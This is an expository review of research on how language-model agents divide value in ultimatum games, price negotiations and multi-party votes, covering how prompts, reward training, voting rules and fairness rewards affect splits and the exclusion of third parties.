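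*Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) analyses bargaining in which a randomly chosen agent makes a proposal and its prospective partners vote simultaneously. With three agents and majority rule, each agent's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium, whatever the coalitions are worth, provided that all these equilibria lead to immediate agreement. Researchers who train agents on such a game can then compare the agents' average earnings with a single prediction instead of choosing the equilibrium that fits best.

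## How do language-model agents split value between two parties?

Unlike the small networks in the previous section, which learned to bargain only from their own rewards, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about prices, haggling and fairness. In recent tests, language models offered between 20% and 60% of a known sum, while in price negotiations one side often took two thirds of the surplus or more. The effects of training on negotiation rewards ranged from almost no lasting change to an increase in surplus share from 24% to 84%.

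### From human text to an offer

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict human-written text, which includes even splits, hard haggling and reports of ultimatum experiments. A model could therefore offer half because people often do, or because it has learned what people do in the ultimatum game. It could also offer one cent, since textbooks give that answer too.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that people prefer. This could make a bargaining agent agreeable and quick to concede. Only a few models are then trained further by negotiating many times and earning rewards for the terms they get. In the main studies of this stage, the model negotiates the same case several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned more than average. If four attempts earn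 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.4, so training reinforces only the last one. Training doesn't always favour larger demands, because demanding a smaller share can earn more on average if it closes more deals.

Finally, the instruction given to the model, called the prompt, sets its role and often its goal. Small details of a prompt could affect the answer. Under a proposer prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model must divide $100 and reply with only a whole number, which leaves no room for written reasoning. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), responders must state the smallest amount they would accept, right after an example in which the responder accepts $40 out of $100. That example may suggest a threshold of $40.

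*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures the threshold from repeated decisions, defining it as the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time. The sums to divide range from 2 to 10 and offers are whole numbers, so when the sum is 2, the smallest positive offer is half the sum.

### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models that anyone can download and run, released between 2023 and April 2025. Even the newest were more than a year old. The same model played both roles in dividing 100 points.

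Seven of the twelve models offered between 47 and 51 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B offered 60 and Qwen2.5-14B offered 40, which matches the average for people. The other three, Gemma2-9B, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill, offered 20 to 22. Several models each made almost the same average offer in every run.

To measure thresholds, Bin Tareaf gave every responder the same fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points. In one version, a responder that refused got nothing, as usual. In the other, it got 40 points for refusing, so a responder that maximizes its points should refuse any offer below 40. The table shows the estimated thresholds for some of the models.

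| Model | Released | Average offer | Threshold if refusal pays 0 | Threshold if refusal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 49 | None | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 22 | Accepts everything | Accepts everything |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 40 | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 60 | 33 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 2023–2024 | 51 | 50 | 45 |

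The offers a model made often made little sense given how it responded to offers. Qwen3-14B offered 50, although it would probably have accepted 33, which would have left the proposer with 67. Gemma2-9B offered 22 but refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, so two copies of it would rarely reach a deal. An even offer from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it expects a low offer to fail.

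Bin Tareaf argues that a threshold is evidence of a preference only if it changes with the incentive. R1-Distill met this test most clearly. When refusal paid 40, it refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points every time, even though refusing guaranteed 40. Qwen3-32B accepted 33 and 37, and its threshold of about 30 was close to where people often start refusing. Bin Tareaf interprets this threshold as a remembered human value, though a single model's threshold could also land there by chance.

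R1-Distill made the lowest average offer and was the only model in the group trained for step-by-step reasoning. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes offers smaller, because Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B offered almost as little without such training. R1-Distill also learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, so we can't infer from its offers what effect rewards for bargaining would have.

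### Haggling over a price

In an ultimatum game, both agents know the sum, so an even split is easy to find. In most price negotiations, the buyer knows only the most it can pay and the seller knows only the least it can accept, so compromises that seem fair can divide the surplus unevenly. Suppose a seller's cost is 50 and a buyer would pay up to 100. If the seller asks for 100, the buyer bids 60, and they meet halfway at 80, the seller gets 60% of the surplus.

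*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 such negotiations among five models. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. The models were first released in March or April 2025, about a year before the paper. All received the same instructions, including advice to open aggressively and make smaller concessions over time. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus when a deal was possible and both sides stayed within their limits.

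| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 41% |

Sellers had an advantage in nearly every pairing, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the seller's opening price. The size of the advantage depended on the model. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when two copies of DeepSeek-V3 negotiated and 67.7% when two copies of o3 did. Because the instructions were the same, the difference must come from the models, though the tournament can't show which stage of their training caused it.

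Agents that bargained hard didn't necessarily close fewer deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than any of them. It closed more than 95% of possible deals in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got both the smallest share and the lowest deal rate, 86%.

The rules can also affect how evenly models divide a surplus. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used results from alternating-offer games between 13 models to calculate which model each side would choose under different rules. In one example, a regulator picked the rules with the fairest expected result, and the two sides received 0.49 and 0.50. After another model became available, the regulator switched rules and the payoffs changed to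 0.52 and 0.46, although neither side used the new model. The near-even split came from the regulator's choice of rules, so it doesn't show that the models preferred equality.

### When equal requests waste value

Splitting each resource equally can leave both agents worse off if they need different things. Suppose two agents are dividing 8 units of wood and 8 of stone. One needs 6 wood and 2 stone for its project, the other needs 2 wood and 6 stone, and each finished project is worth 60 points. If both take 4 of each, neither can finish and both get nothing, but they would get 60 points each if each took what its project needs.

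In May 2026, Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested models on problems of this kind in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. The models were GPT-5 mini (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Qwen 3.5 Flash (2026). Each agent had its own projects and could send up to five messages before both submitted their requests. If the requests exceeded the supply, neither agent earned anything.

Both agents requested the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of the 2,880 rounds, and 48.8% of the rounds with equal requests fell short of the best joint outcome. These suboptimal equal requests made up 7.3% of rounds for Sonnet 4.5, 6.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 4.7% for GPT-5 mini. Yao and colleagues think the agents made equal requests to avoid finding out what each side needed.

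Equal requests did about as well as the average round, or somewhat worse, depending on whether their 48.8% failure rate includes rounds in which requests exceeded the supply. The average of the success rates that Yao and colleagues report implies that agents missed the best joint outcome in about 48% of all rounds, or about 38% if rounds with excess requests are left out.

The best joint outcome also isn't always the fairest, because in some of the games it required one agent to earn less than the other. The agents could have taken turns getting the larger reward, but the higher earner changed from one round to the next in only 16.3% of cases. An equal request that lowers the total might still give the worse-off agent more.

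When Yao and colleagues showed a pair of models each other's projects from the start, suboptimal equal requests fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, and total earnings rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. But the share of rounds in which the agents reached the best joint outcome fell slightly, from 52.9% to 50.0%, partly because they more often stuck to an early plan that could have been better.

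### Does reward training erode even splits?

Singh's *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews research suggesting that language models learn fairness in pretraining and lose it when trained on rewards. Singh attributes the first finding to Bhattacharya and colleagues and the second to Lewis and colleagues (2017), who in *Deal or no deal?* trained neural networks to divide sets of items through written dialogue. According to Singh, the network trained only on human dialogues reached roughly symmetric outcomes, but the one trained further on rewards did not.

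The networks in the 2017 study were much simpler than today's language models and learned from people negotiating in the same task, so their results are weak evidence of what a modern model learns from general text. Singh also reports that Chawla and colleagues found selfish reinforcement learning does not inevitably reduce fairness.

Equal average earnings are weak evidence of fairness, because two copies of the same agent in interchangeable roles earn the same on average however selfish they are. A reward-trained agent facing an untrained one may earn more just because it has become better at bargaining. A stronger test is to compare the same model's splits before and after reward training.

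Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made such a comparison with Qwen3-30B, in a version from July 2025. The model played a buyer, and an untrained copy of the same model played the seller. If they reached a deal at price *P*, the buyer's reward was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|},$$

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* the seller's cost. When the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. Walking away earned zero, and bidding over budget earned −1.

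Before this reward-based training, the buyer got 24% of the surplus in the deals it made. Afterwards it got 84%, and its deal rate rose from 73% to 92%. GPT-5.4, a much newer model that had no such training, got 44% in the same role. The rewards clearly made the trained buyer take far more, but the split was already uneven before training, with 76% going to the seller.

In one example, the untrained buyer had a budget of $56 and opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered its full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 for the same product, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and got the deal at that price. The untrained buyer treated its limit as a target, so its small share probably came from poor bargaining more than from generosity.

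The buyer learned to open with very low bids within 12 rounds of training, but the seller then refused so often that the buyer's average reward stopped rising. The buyer raised its opening bids for a while and later lowered them again, this time without losing deals. Liu and colleagues credit this to better persuasion. Since the seller never changed during training, the buyer could also have learned what worked on that particular seller.

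The gains carried over to GPT-5.4 as the seller, but they were smaller. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus per deal. These can't both be right, because a quarter of negotiations ended without a deal, and the buyer earned at most zero in those. The trained buyer got 41% of the surplus per deal if 0.408 is the share, or about 54% if it is the average reward, compared with 4% before training.

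In another 2025 study, Bergemann and colleagues got almost the opposite result with smaller Qwen3 models. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and then used rewards to train them in negotiations against GPT-4.1. The buyer with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got 22% of the surplus before training, 41% after imitation and 20% after reward training.

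Reward training can lower an agent's share of the surplus because demanding less can close enough extra deals to earn more overall, as happened with the 14-billion-parameter seller. Before imitation or reward training, it took 39% of the surplus and closed 97% of possible deals, for an average of 0.38 per negotiation. After imitating DeepSeek-R1, it demanded more but closed only 49%. Even with a 68% share, the highest that the imitation-trained sellers reached in any price range, it would have averaged 0.34. Reward training brought its share back to 40% and its deal rate to 99%, for an average of 0.40.

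That explanation doesn't fit the smaller buyer, whose share halved during reward training without any rise in its deal rate. The share of the surplus made up only 1 of a possible 2.5 points in its reward, which also covered things like correctly formatted actions. Liu's buyer had a more direct incentive to lower the price and faced a weaker seller. The two studies differ in so many ways that it's unclear which difference matters most.

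In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. They trained four sellers from the 2026 Gemma 4 family on contracts with seven to ten terms and evaluated them against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A seller scored from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 for failing to reach a deal. Both sides can gain when they care about different terms, so these scores aren't shares of a fixed surplus.

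At the same learning rate, training raised the average score by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the learning rate raised the second-smallest model's gain from 0.023 to 0.089, so a small gain may reflect the training settings rather than the model's limits. The 12-billion-parameter seller's score rose from 0.525 to 0.601 at this higher rate, while Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.515 and 0.504 as sellers.

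The rise to 0.601 need not have come at the buyers' expense. Replacing a failed negotiation with a deal worth 0.6 adds 0.9 to the score, so about eight more deals per hundred negotiations could explain the rise. A seller can also gain by trading a term it cares little about for one it values highly. Reward training can therefore raise an agent's earnings without making the division less equal.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller accepted $19.00 for an item that had cost it $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The trained seller sold the same item for $32.50. The paper reports that the seller's share of the gap between cost and list price rose from 1.5% to 84.7%. If the surplus is instead measured from cost to the $38.37 that the second buyer could pay, the trained seller got about 70% of it. But the seller could choose among three buyers, so this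 wasn't ordinary two-party bargaining.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that reward training erodes even splits. Reward training can make an agent take far more than half, as Liu's buyer did, but it had little lasting effect on the division in Bergemann's study. Before training, the models in both studies also got well below half, rather than an even share. All the models in these before-and-after comparisons had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparisons can't show how pretraining alone affects offers.

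### Separating the instruction from the training

The instructions given to an agent can change a split as much as training does. Liu and colleagues kept the buyer the same and gave the seller different instructions on how to behave. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in the deals it made.

| Seller's instruction | Buyer before reward training | Buyer after reward training |
|---|---|---|
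| Negotiate, with no particular style | 24% | 84% |
| Plead for a higher price | 15% | 70% |
| Insult and threaten the buyer | 5% | 50% |
| Refuse nearly all offers | 0% | 13% |

Each row compares buyers with different training against the same seller, and each column compares sellers with different instructions against the same buyer. Training raised the buyer's share against every seller. But telling an untrained seller to refuse nearly everything cut the trained buyer's share from 84% to 13%, a bigger change than training produced in any row. A company that tested its agent only against neutral sellers could greatly overestimate what the agent would earn.

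Even prompt changes that add no information can affect how much a model offers. Bin Tareaf kept the models and rules the same but varied how the prompt presented the same facts, for example by putting the description of the agent in a table. The average ultimatum offers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B varied by nearly half the sum across these versions. Each version had only two runs of 50 games, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A model's average offer under a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model's training.

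Training changed how Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers opened negotiations, even though their instructions stayed the same. The prompt told them to open conversationally and to propose only terms they mentioned in their message. Before training, the sellers proposed at least one term in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, the two largest sellers did so in 77% and nearly 100% of negotiations, usually proposing more than six terms. These opening proposals would have given them scores of about 0.75, and they conceded only about 0.13 of that before reaching a deal.

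## Do language-model agents strike deals at a third party's expense?

When two language models haggle over a price, either can walk away, so neither has to accept a deal that is worse than no deal. With three or more agents, a vote can impose a deal on agents who opposed it. In the few tests with such votes, language models told to maximize their own payoff often proposed deals that would leave another party worse off than no deal at all. Whether these deals passed depended heavily on how many votes they needed.

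The harm can also be greater than in most of the earlier experiments, because an outvoted agent in the games below can end up with less than its fallback payoff. In Okada and Riedl's experiment with people, an excluded player got nothing, which was the same as their fallback payoff.

### A plan that two of three groups support

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one language model represent three groups, A, B and C, using a separate call for each decision. Ali instructed each representative to get the best payoff for its own group. B asks for one of four plans, A chooses the one plan that goes to a vote, and all three vote. If the plan fails, each group gets its fallback payoff.

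In one game, B asked for a plan that would have left everyone better off, but A put a different one to the vote. The last two columns show what would happen if every group voted for plans that were better for it than its fallback.

| Plan | A gets | B gets | C gets | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by B | 51 | 58 | 60 | Passes | Passes |
| Offered by A | 77 | 33 | 71 | Passes | Fails |
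| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | Passes | Passes |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | – | – |

A and C voted for the plan, and B, which would have lost 9 points, voted against it. Ali ran this game only under unanimity, so the plan failed and all three groups got their fallback payoffs. The same votes would have passed the plan under majority rule.

The exclusion inequality explains why the voting rule matters. Under majority rule, A and C can pass a plan without B, so A doesn't need B's consent, and winning it would reduce A's payoff by at least 20 points, from 77 to 57 or less. Under unanimity, nothing passes without B, and B's consent raises A's payoff by 16 points, from the fallback of 41 to 57. A selfish proposer that foresaw the votes would therefore offer the plan that gives it 77 under majority rule and the one that gives it 57 under unanimity. A offered the 77-point plan under unanimity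 and ended up with 41.

The plan that B blocked also had the largest total, 181 points compared with 169 for the plan B requested. If A could have transferred 20 of its points to B, the three groups would have received 57, 53 and 71, and all would have had reason to accept. Ali's representatives could only choose from a fixed list of plans, so some of the conflict arose because they couldn't transfer points.

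### Majority rule and unanimity

Ali compared the two voting rules in an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1. In each of 12 games with conflicting interests, the representatives chose from eight plans, only one of which was better than the fallback for everyone. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two each made a counteroffer, and the proposer then made a final offer. Ali ran this last stage twice for each game and rule, once showing the proposer only the counteroffers and once also showing the messages that came with them, which gave 24 final votes under each rule.

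| Result | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Deal that cost one group points | 15 | 0 |
| Deal that helped all three groups | 0 | 2 |
| No deal | 9 | 22 |

The majority results resemble Baron and Ferejohn's prediction that a proposer will offer shares only to those whose votes it needs. At least one representative voted against each of the 15 harmful deals, so requiring all three votes would have blocked every one, even if the offers had stayed the same. In six other games, the groups' interests were aligned and the representatives always passed the plan that was best for everyone, so unanimity didn't prevent agreement in general.

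Across all 18 games, the worst-off group's payoff was about 5 points higher under unanimity on a 0-to-100 scale. But unanimity mostly replaced harmful deals with no deal, even though every conflict game had a plan that would have helped all three groups. The two responding representatives never suggested that plan in their 24 counteroffers under unanimity, and the proposer put it to a vote only twice.

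Seeing the others' messages had no clear effect on how much proposers conceded. Ali notes that requiring unanimity can also delay agreement when three people bargain. These models had only one final vote, so if they disagreed, they lost the whole deal instead of reaching it later.

### Why proposers made offers that were bound to fail

Ali then tested Qwen3-Next-80B in games with the example's four-plan structure, where every plan needed a unanimous vote. In each of 60 games, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that a plan needed three yes votes. One copy also received a count of how many groups would gain from each plan. Showing this count raised the number of mutually beneficial deals from 6 to 31.

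| Plan that the proposer offered | Without the counts | With the counts |
|---|---|---|
| The mutual gain that the other group requested | 4 | 17 |
| The mutual gain that paid the proposer more | 2 | 14 |
| The plan that harmed the group making the request | 54 | 29 |

The voters never saw the counts. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose voted against all 83 harmful offers. The difference between the two copies therefore came entirely from their proposals.

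Greed alone can't explain the 54 harmful offers the model made without the counts, because a purely selfish proposer that anticipated the votes would have chosen the plan in the second row every time. In the example, always offering the harmful plan earns the proposer 41, less than the 47.5 it would average by picking one of the four plans at random. The model seems to have compared its own payoffs well enough but not worked out how the others would vote. In a preliminary test, it had correctly identified its own highest payoff in 11 of 12 cases.

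Even with the counts, the proposer did little better than chance. It offered a plan that helped everyone in 31 of 60 games, and a random choice would have done so half the time, because two of the four plans helped everyone. Ali points out that the proposer may also have followed a simple rule of choosing a plan marked with a three. The nearly even split between the two plans with a three fits that explanation, because a proposer calculating its own best outcome should have preferred the one that gave it more.

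The requests aren't evidence of a preference for fairness either. In all 60 games, the group at risk asked for a plan that would help everyone. But the menu was designed so that the plan that paid this group the most also helped everyone, so a group that cared only about its own payoff would have made the same requests.

In an earlier set of 60 games, mutually beneficial deals rose from 1 to 37 when one proposer saw both the counts and a reminder of the voting rule. The later experiment gave both copies the reminder, so it is better evidence that the counts themselves made a difference. The two sets used different games, so we can't tell how much the reminder added by comparing their results.

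GPT-4.1 showed a similar weakness. Ali used the records of its 12 unanimity games with conflicting interests to ask the model for new final offers, which nobody voted on. It proposed the compromise once with the standard instructions, and nine times when the prompt also included the counts and the voting threshold and told it to assume that groups support gains and oppose losses.

The voters' perfect record shows that a veto works under Ali's conditions for a model that can use it, but other models may not use it well. Ali selected Qwen3-Next-80B with a test that required it to reject losing offers when its vote would decide the result, and a smaller model didn't qualify. During the games, Ali also showed each voter its payoff from the offer next to its fallback.

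Ali's paper is a preprint, and it covers simple games with known payoffs and one final offer. The same model played all three roles in each experiment. Ali designed the later experiments in response to the earlier results and didn't apply a statistical correction for the whole series. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the current frontier. The 15 harmful deals were made under an instruction to maximize one group's payoff, so they can't show what the models would do with a more general instruction, such as to negotiate a good agreement.

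### Agents that vote against their own interests

Other language models have accepted deals worth less than their own fallback payoffs when they had to work out the value themselves. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate over five issues, with four options for each. Each party had a private score for every option and had to add up five scores to work out a deal's value to itself. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's.

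The table shows how often the parties reached a deal in the basic version of the experiment, and how often a party accepted a deal worth less than its fallback. The second percentage appears to be a share of the deals, not of all games.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Games with a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% |
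| GPT-5.4-Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | On | 47.0% | 0% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in nearly every game, but in two thirds of those deals at least one agent had voted against its own interest. A high rate of agreement can therefore be a sign that agents aren't protecting themselves. Sarker and colleagues tested two models both with and without reasoning, and both made far fewer of these mistakes with it. Grok-4.1-Fast also reached fewer deals with reasoning.

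Even a party that avoids these mistakes and correctly votes no can end up below its fallback, because a deal needs only four of the five votes. The percentages in the last column don't include such cases, so the zeros for Grok and Gemini don't mean that no party was harmed.

### Deals that suit five parties out of six

An older test gives a rough idea of how often language models told to compromise agree to deals that fall short of one party's minimum. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a construction project. A deal had to meet the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the company that proposed the project and the party that provided the budget. Of the 720 possible deals, 55 met this condition, including 12 that met all six parties' minimums.

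GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81% of games, but a deal that suited everyone in only 33%. In almost half the games, the final deal passed but left one party below its minimum. Still, 41% of GPT-4's passing deals suited everyone, compared with the 22% expected if the agents had picked among passing deals at random.

In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with other models, running 20 games with each.

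| Model | Games with a passing deal | Games with a deal that suited all six |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% |

The two DeepSeek models, which were trained in step-by-step reasoning, left a party below its minimum much less often than the others. But the results also depend on the game, so a single game can't show whether a model tends to sacrifice a third party. In this game, all 17 of Qwen2.5-72B's passing deals left somebody below its minimum. In another game, where well over half of the passing deals met the minimums of all six parties, all 16 of its passing deals did.

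The original figures may also be somewhat too high. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the evaluation code lowered the proposing company's minimum by 10 points in every game. The code also replaced the company's final proposal with its last valid one if the final proposal was invalid.

The agents that lost out in these games had little power to prevent it. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the company alone chose the final deal, and the program cast the other parties' votes according to their scores. Those parties could only try to persuade the company. The company couldn't see their scores, so it may have left a party out by mistake. It also had a reason to include everyone, because a unanimous deal earned it a 10-point bonus.

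In many versions of the game, a single agent that never talked to the others did about as well as the full group. The proposer's assumptions about what the others want may therefore affect who loses out more than the bargaining does.

Measures of overall equality can miss this kind of harm. García and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gains equally and approaches 1 when one party gets everything. With the prompt that worked best, GPT-4o mini's deals had a coefficient of 0.11, but none of them suited all six parties. A party with a high minimum can score close to everyone else and still be worse off than with no deal.

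Abdelnabi and colleagues also instructed one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party, and promised it a higher score if there was no deal. When they named the target, that party got a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked especially well when the attacker wanted the same things as the two parties with a veto. When the attacker had to choose its own target, the other agents often kept to proposals that most parties supported. These results show that GPT-4 could follow an instruction to work against a third party, but they don't show that it would do so unprompted.

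### Choosing partners as well as shares

In all of these tests, the experimenters decided who took part, and the agents negotiated only over the terms. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) instead let six agents choose which group to join to answer questions. The agents ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. An arrangement counted as stable if no agent said it would rather move to another group or work alone.

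The best prompt asked agents to compare each group's skills and costs, and it led to stable arrangements in 73% of cases, compared with 42% for a simple question about their preference. But stability here depends on what the agents said they preferred, and their answers could conflict with the payoffs. Let $m(S)$ be the average, over three skills, of the best score that any member of group $S$ has. Each member's payoff is then

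$$\frac{m(S) - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}}{|S|}.$$

With the skill scores that Guo and colleagues report, an agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair, so by this formula every agent should work alone. In one example that they count as stable, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined two others, which would have cut its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

The rules also made exclusion impossible to study, because an agent could join any group without the members' consent. Members split their group's value equally, so an agent couldn't offer to take less in return for a place. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) lets language-model agents bargain over payment for their contributions, but Guo and colleagues point out that it assumes everyone belongs to the same coalition.

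*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides games in which, each turn, one player picks a partner and proposes actions that the two of them will take. These commitments are binding and can help or hurt players who have no say in the deal. Some of the games are based on position papers that people wrote while playing the roles of countries in a climate negotiation exercise. GPT-5.2 turned the papers into games, but the players were planning programs, so the results don't show how language models would bargain.

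The main measure was the total gain across all players compared with no negotiation. In the five climate games, one planning method raised the total by 27 points on average, while another lowered it by 83, though both averages are uncertain. A fall in the total means at least one player lost, but a player can also lose when the total rises. For example, if two players gain 30 each and a third loses 20, the total rises by 40. To measure deals at a third party's expense, researchers would need to report each player's gain or loss separately.

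Few studies let language models choose both their partners and how to divide the gains. The three delivery firms would make a simple test, because whether a proposer gains by including both other firms depends on how much each demands. In Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games, the lowest offer that language models would accept varied widely from model to model, so different models could form very different coalitions.

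## What can a designer change to get more equal splits or wider coalitions?

Designers can change what agents learn to value, which agents they meet, the rules for signing and leaving agreements, and the proposals they receive. Most of these changes can raise the smallest share in a deal. It is harder to get agents to include one they would gain by leaving out, and some changes that raise the smallest share make exclusion more likely.

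### Rewarding agents for equality

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave learning agents a utility function that economists had developed to describe people. In a group of *n*, an agent that receives $x_i$ gets a utility of

$$u_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{x_j > x_i}(x_j - x_i) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{x_j < x_i}(x_i - x_j).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much the agent dislikes being behind others, and $\beta$ is how much it dislikes being ahead. People usually mind being behind more. In most of the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.6 and $\beta$ was 0.3.

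Suppose two such agents divide 100 and the proposer offers 20. The responder would be 60 behind, so its utility from accepting would be 20 − 0.6 × 60, or −16. It refuses, because refusing leaves both agents with nothing and gives it a utility of zero. An offer of 30 gives it 30 − 0.6 × 40, or 6, so it accepts. In general, the responder accepts any share of at least $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, which is 27.3% when $\alpha = 0.6$. This threshold stays below half however high $\alpha$ is.

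Each unit the proposer keeps beyond half adds one to its utility but also widens the gap by two, which subtracts $2\beta$. The proposer therefore keeps as much as the responder will allow if $\beta$ is below 0.5, and prefers an even split if $\beta$ is above 0.5, even when the responder would accept anything.

| Proposer's $\beta$ | Can the responder refuse? | Average split after learning |
|---|---|---|
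| 0.3 | No | 100 / 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 / 27.7 |
| 0.7 | No | 50.1 / 49.9 |

The proposer learned by comparing its usual claim with a slightly different one and moving towards whichever gave more utility. The responder followed the formula and didn't learn, so the results show that a proposer can find an inequality-averse responder's limit, but not that responders would learn to be inequality-averse. The runs started from an equal split. Other starting points led to the same result if the responder accepted them, but a proposer that started with a refused offer had nothing to learn from.

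De Jong and colleagues also tested larger groups, in which agents claimed shares in turn and the last agent took what was left. Three agents ended up with 41, 41 and 18. In a group of $n$, the lowest share the last agent accepts is $\alpha/(\alpha n + n - 1)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, this is 55% of an equal share in a group of two, 47% in a group of three and 40% in a group of ten, so the same dislike of inequality protects the worst-off agent less in a larger group.

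A proposer with a $\beta$ of 0.7 gives 50 to a responder that would have accepted 27.3. A firm has little reason to give its own agent such a reward, but the operator of a platform where all the agents bargain might have one.

### A fairness reward that also pays for failed deals

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, added a fairness reward to Q-learners that bargain repeatedly with the same partner. As in *Decoding fairness*, offers and thresholds could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Each agent keeps one table of scores, $Q_P$, for its own share and another, $Q_F$, for a fairness reward *r* that it receives whenever both agents' payoffs are equal. It updates both tables by the usual rule and takes the action with the highest combined score:

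$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q_P(s,a) + \omega\,Q_F(s,a).$$

With no weight on fairness ($\omega = 0$), proposers offer half and responders demand half about 85% of the time. The table shows results for higher weights when *r* is 0.2.

| Fairness weight $\omega$ | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly offer half, sometimes less | Mostly demand half |
| 0.5 | Nearly always offer half | Mostly willing to accept 0.3 |
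| 0.8 | Nearly always offer half | Mostly demand half |

Zhang and colleagues describe the responders at the middle weight as forgiving, because they accept the occasional low offer from a fair proposer. The way the reward is defined suggests why they become strict again. Once proposers aim to offer half, the choice between a threshold of 0.3 and one of 0.5 matters only when a proposer makes a low offer at random. Accepting that offer brings the responder 0.3 and no fairness reward. Refusing it leaves both agents with zero, and because zero equals zero, the responder receives the fairness reward. Ignoring later effects, refusing is better when

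$$\omega r > 0.3(1-\omega), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \omega > \frac{0.3}{0.3 + r}.$$

When *r* is 0.2, the switch comes at a weight of 0.6, which is between the weights at which responders are lenient (0.5) and strict (0.8). When only fairness counts, responders choose all three thresholds about equally often, including the 0.8 threshold, at which they refuse even splits.

A designer could give the fairness reward only for completed deals. By the same calculation, responders would stay lenient at every weight below 1. This leniency is harmless as long as proposers also receive the reward, but a selfish proposer from another company could offer such a responder 0.3 and keep 0.7.

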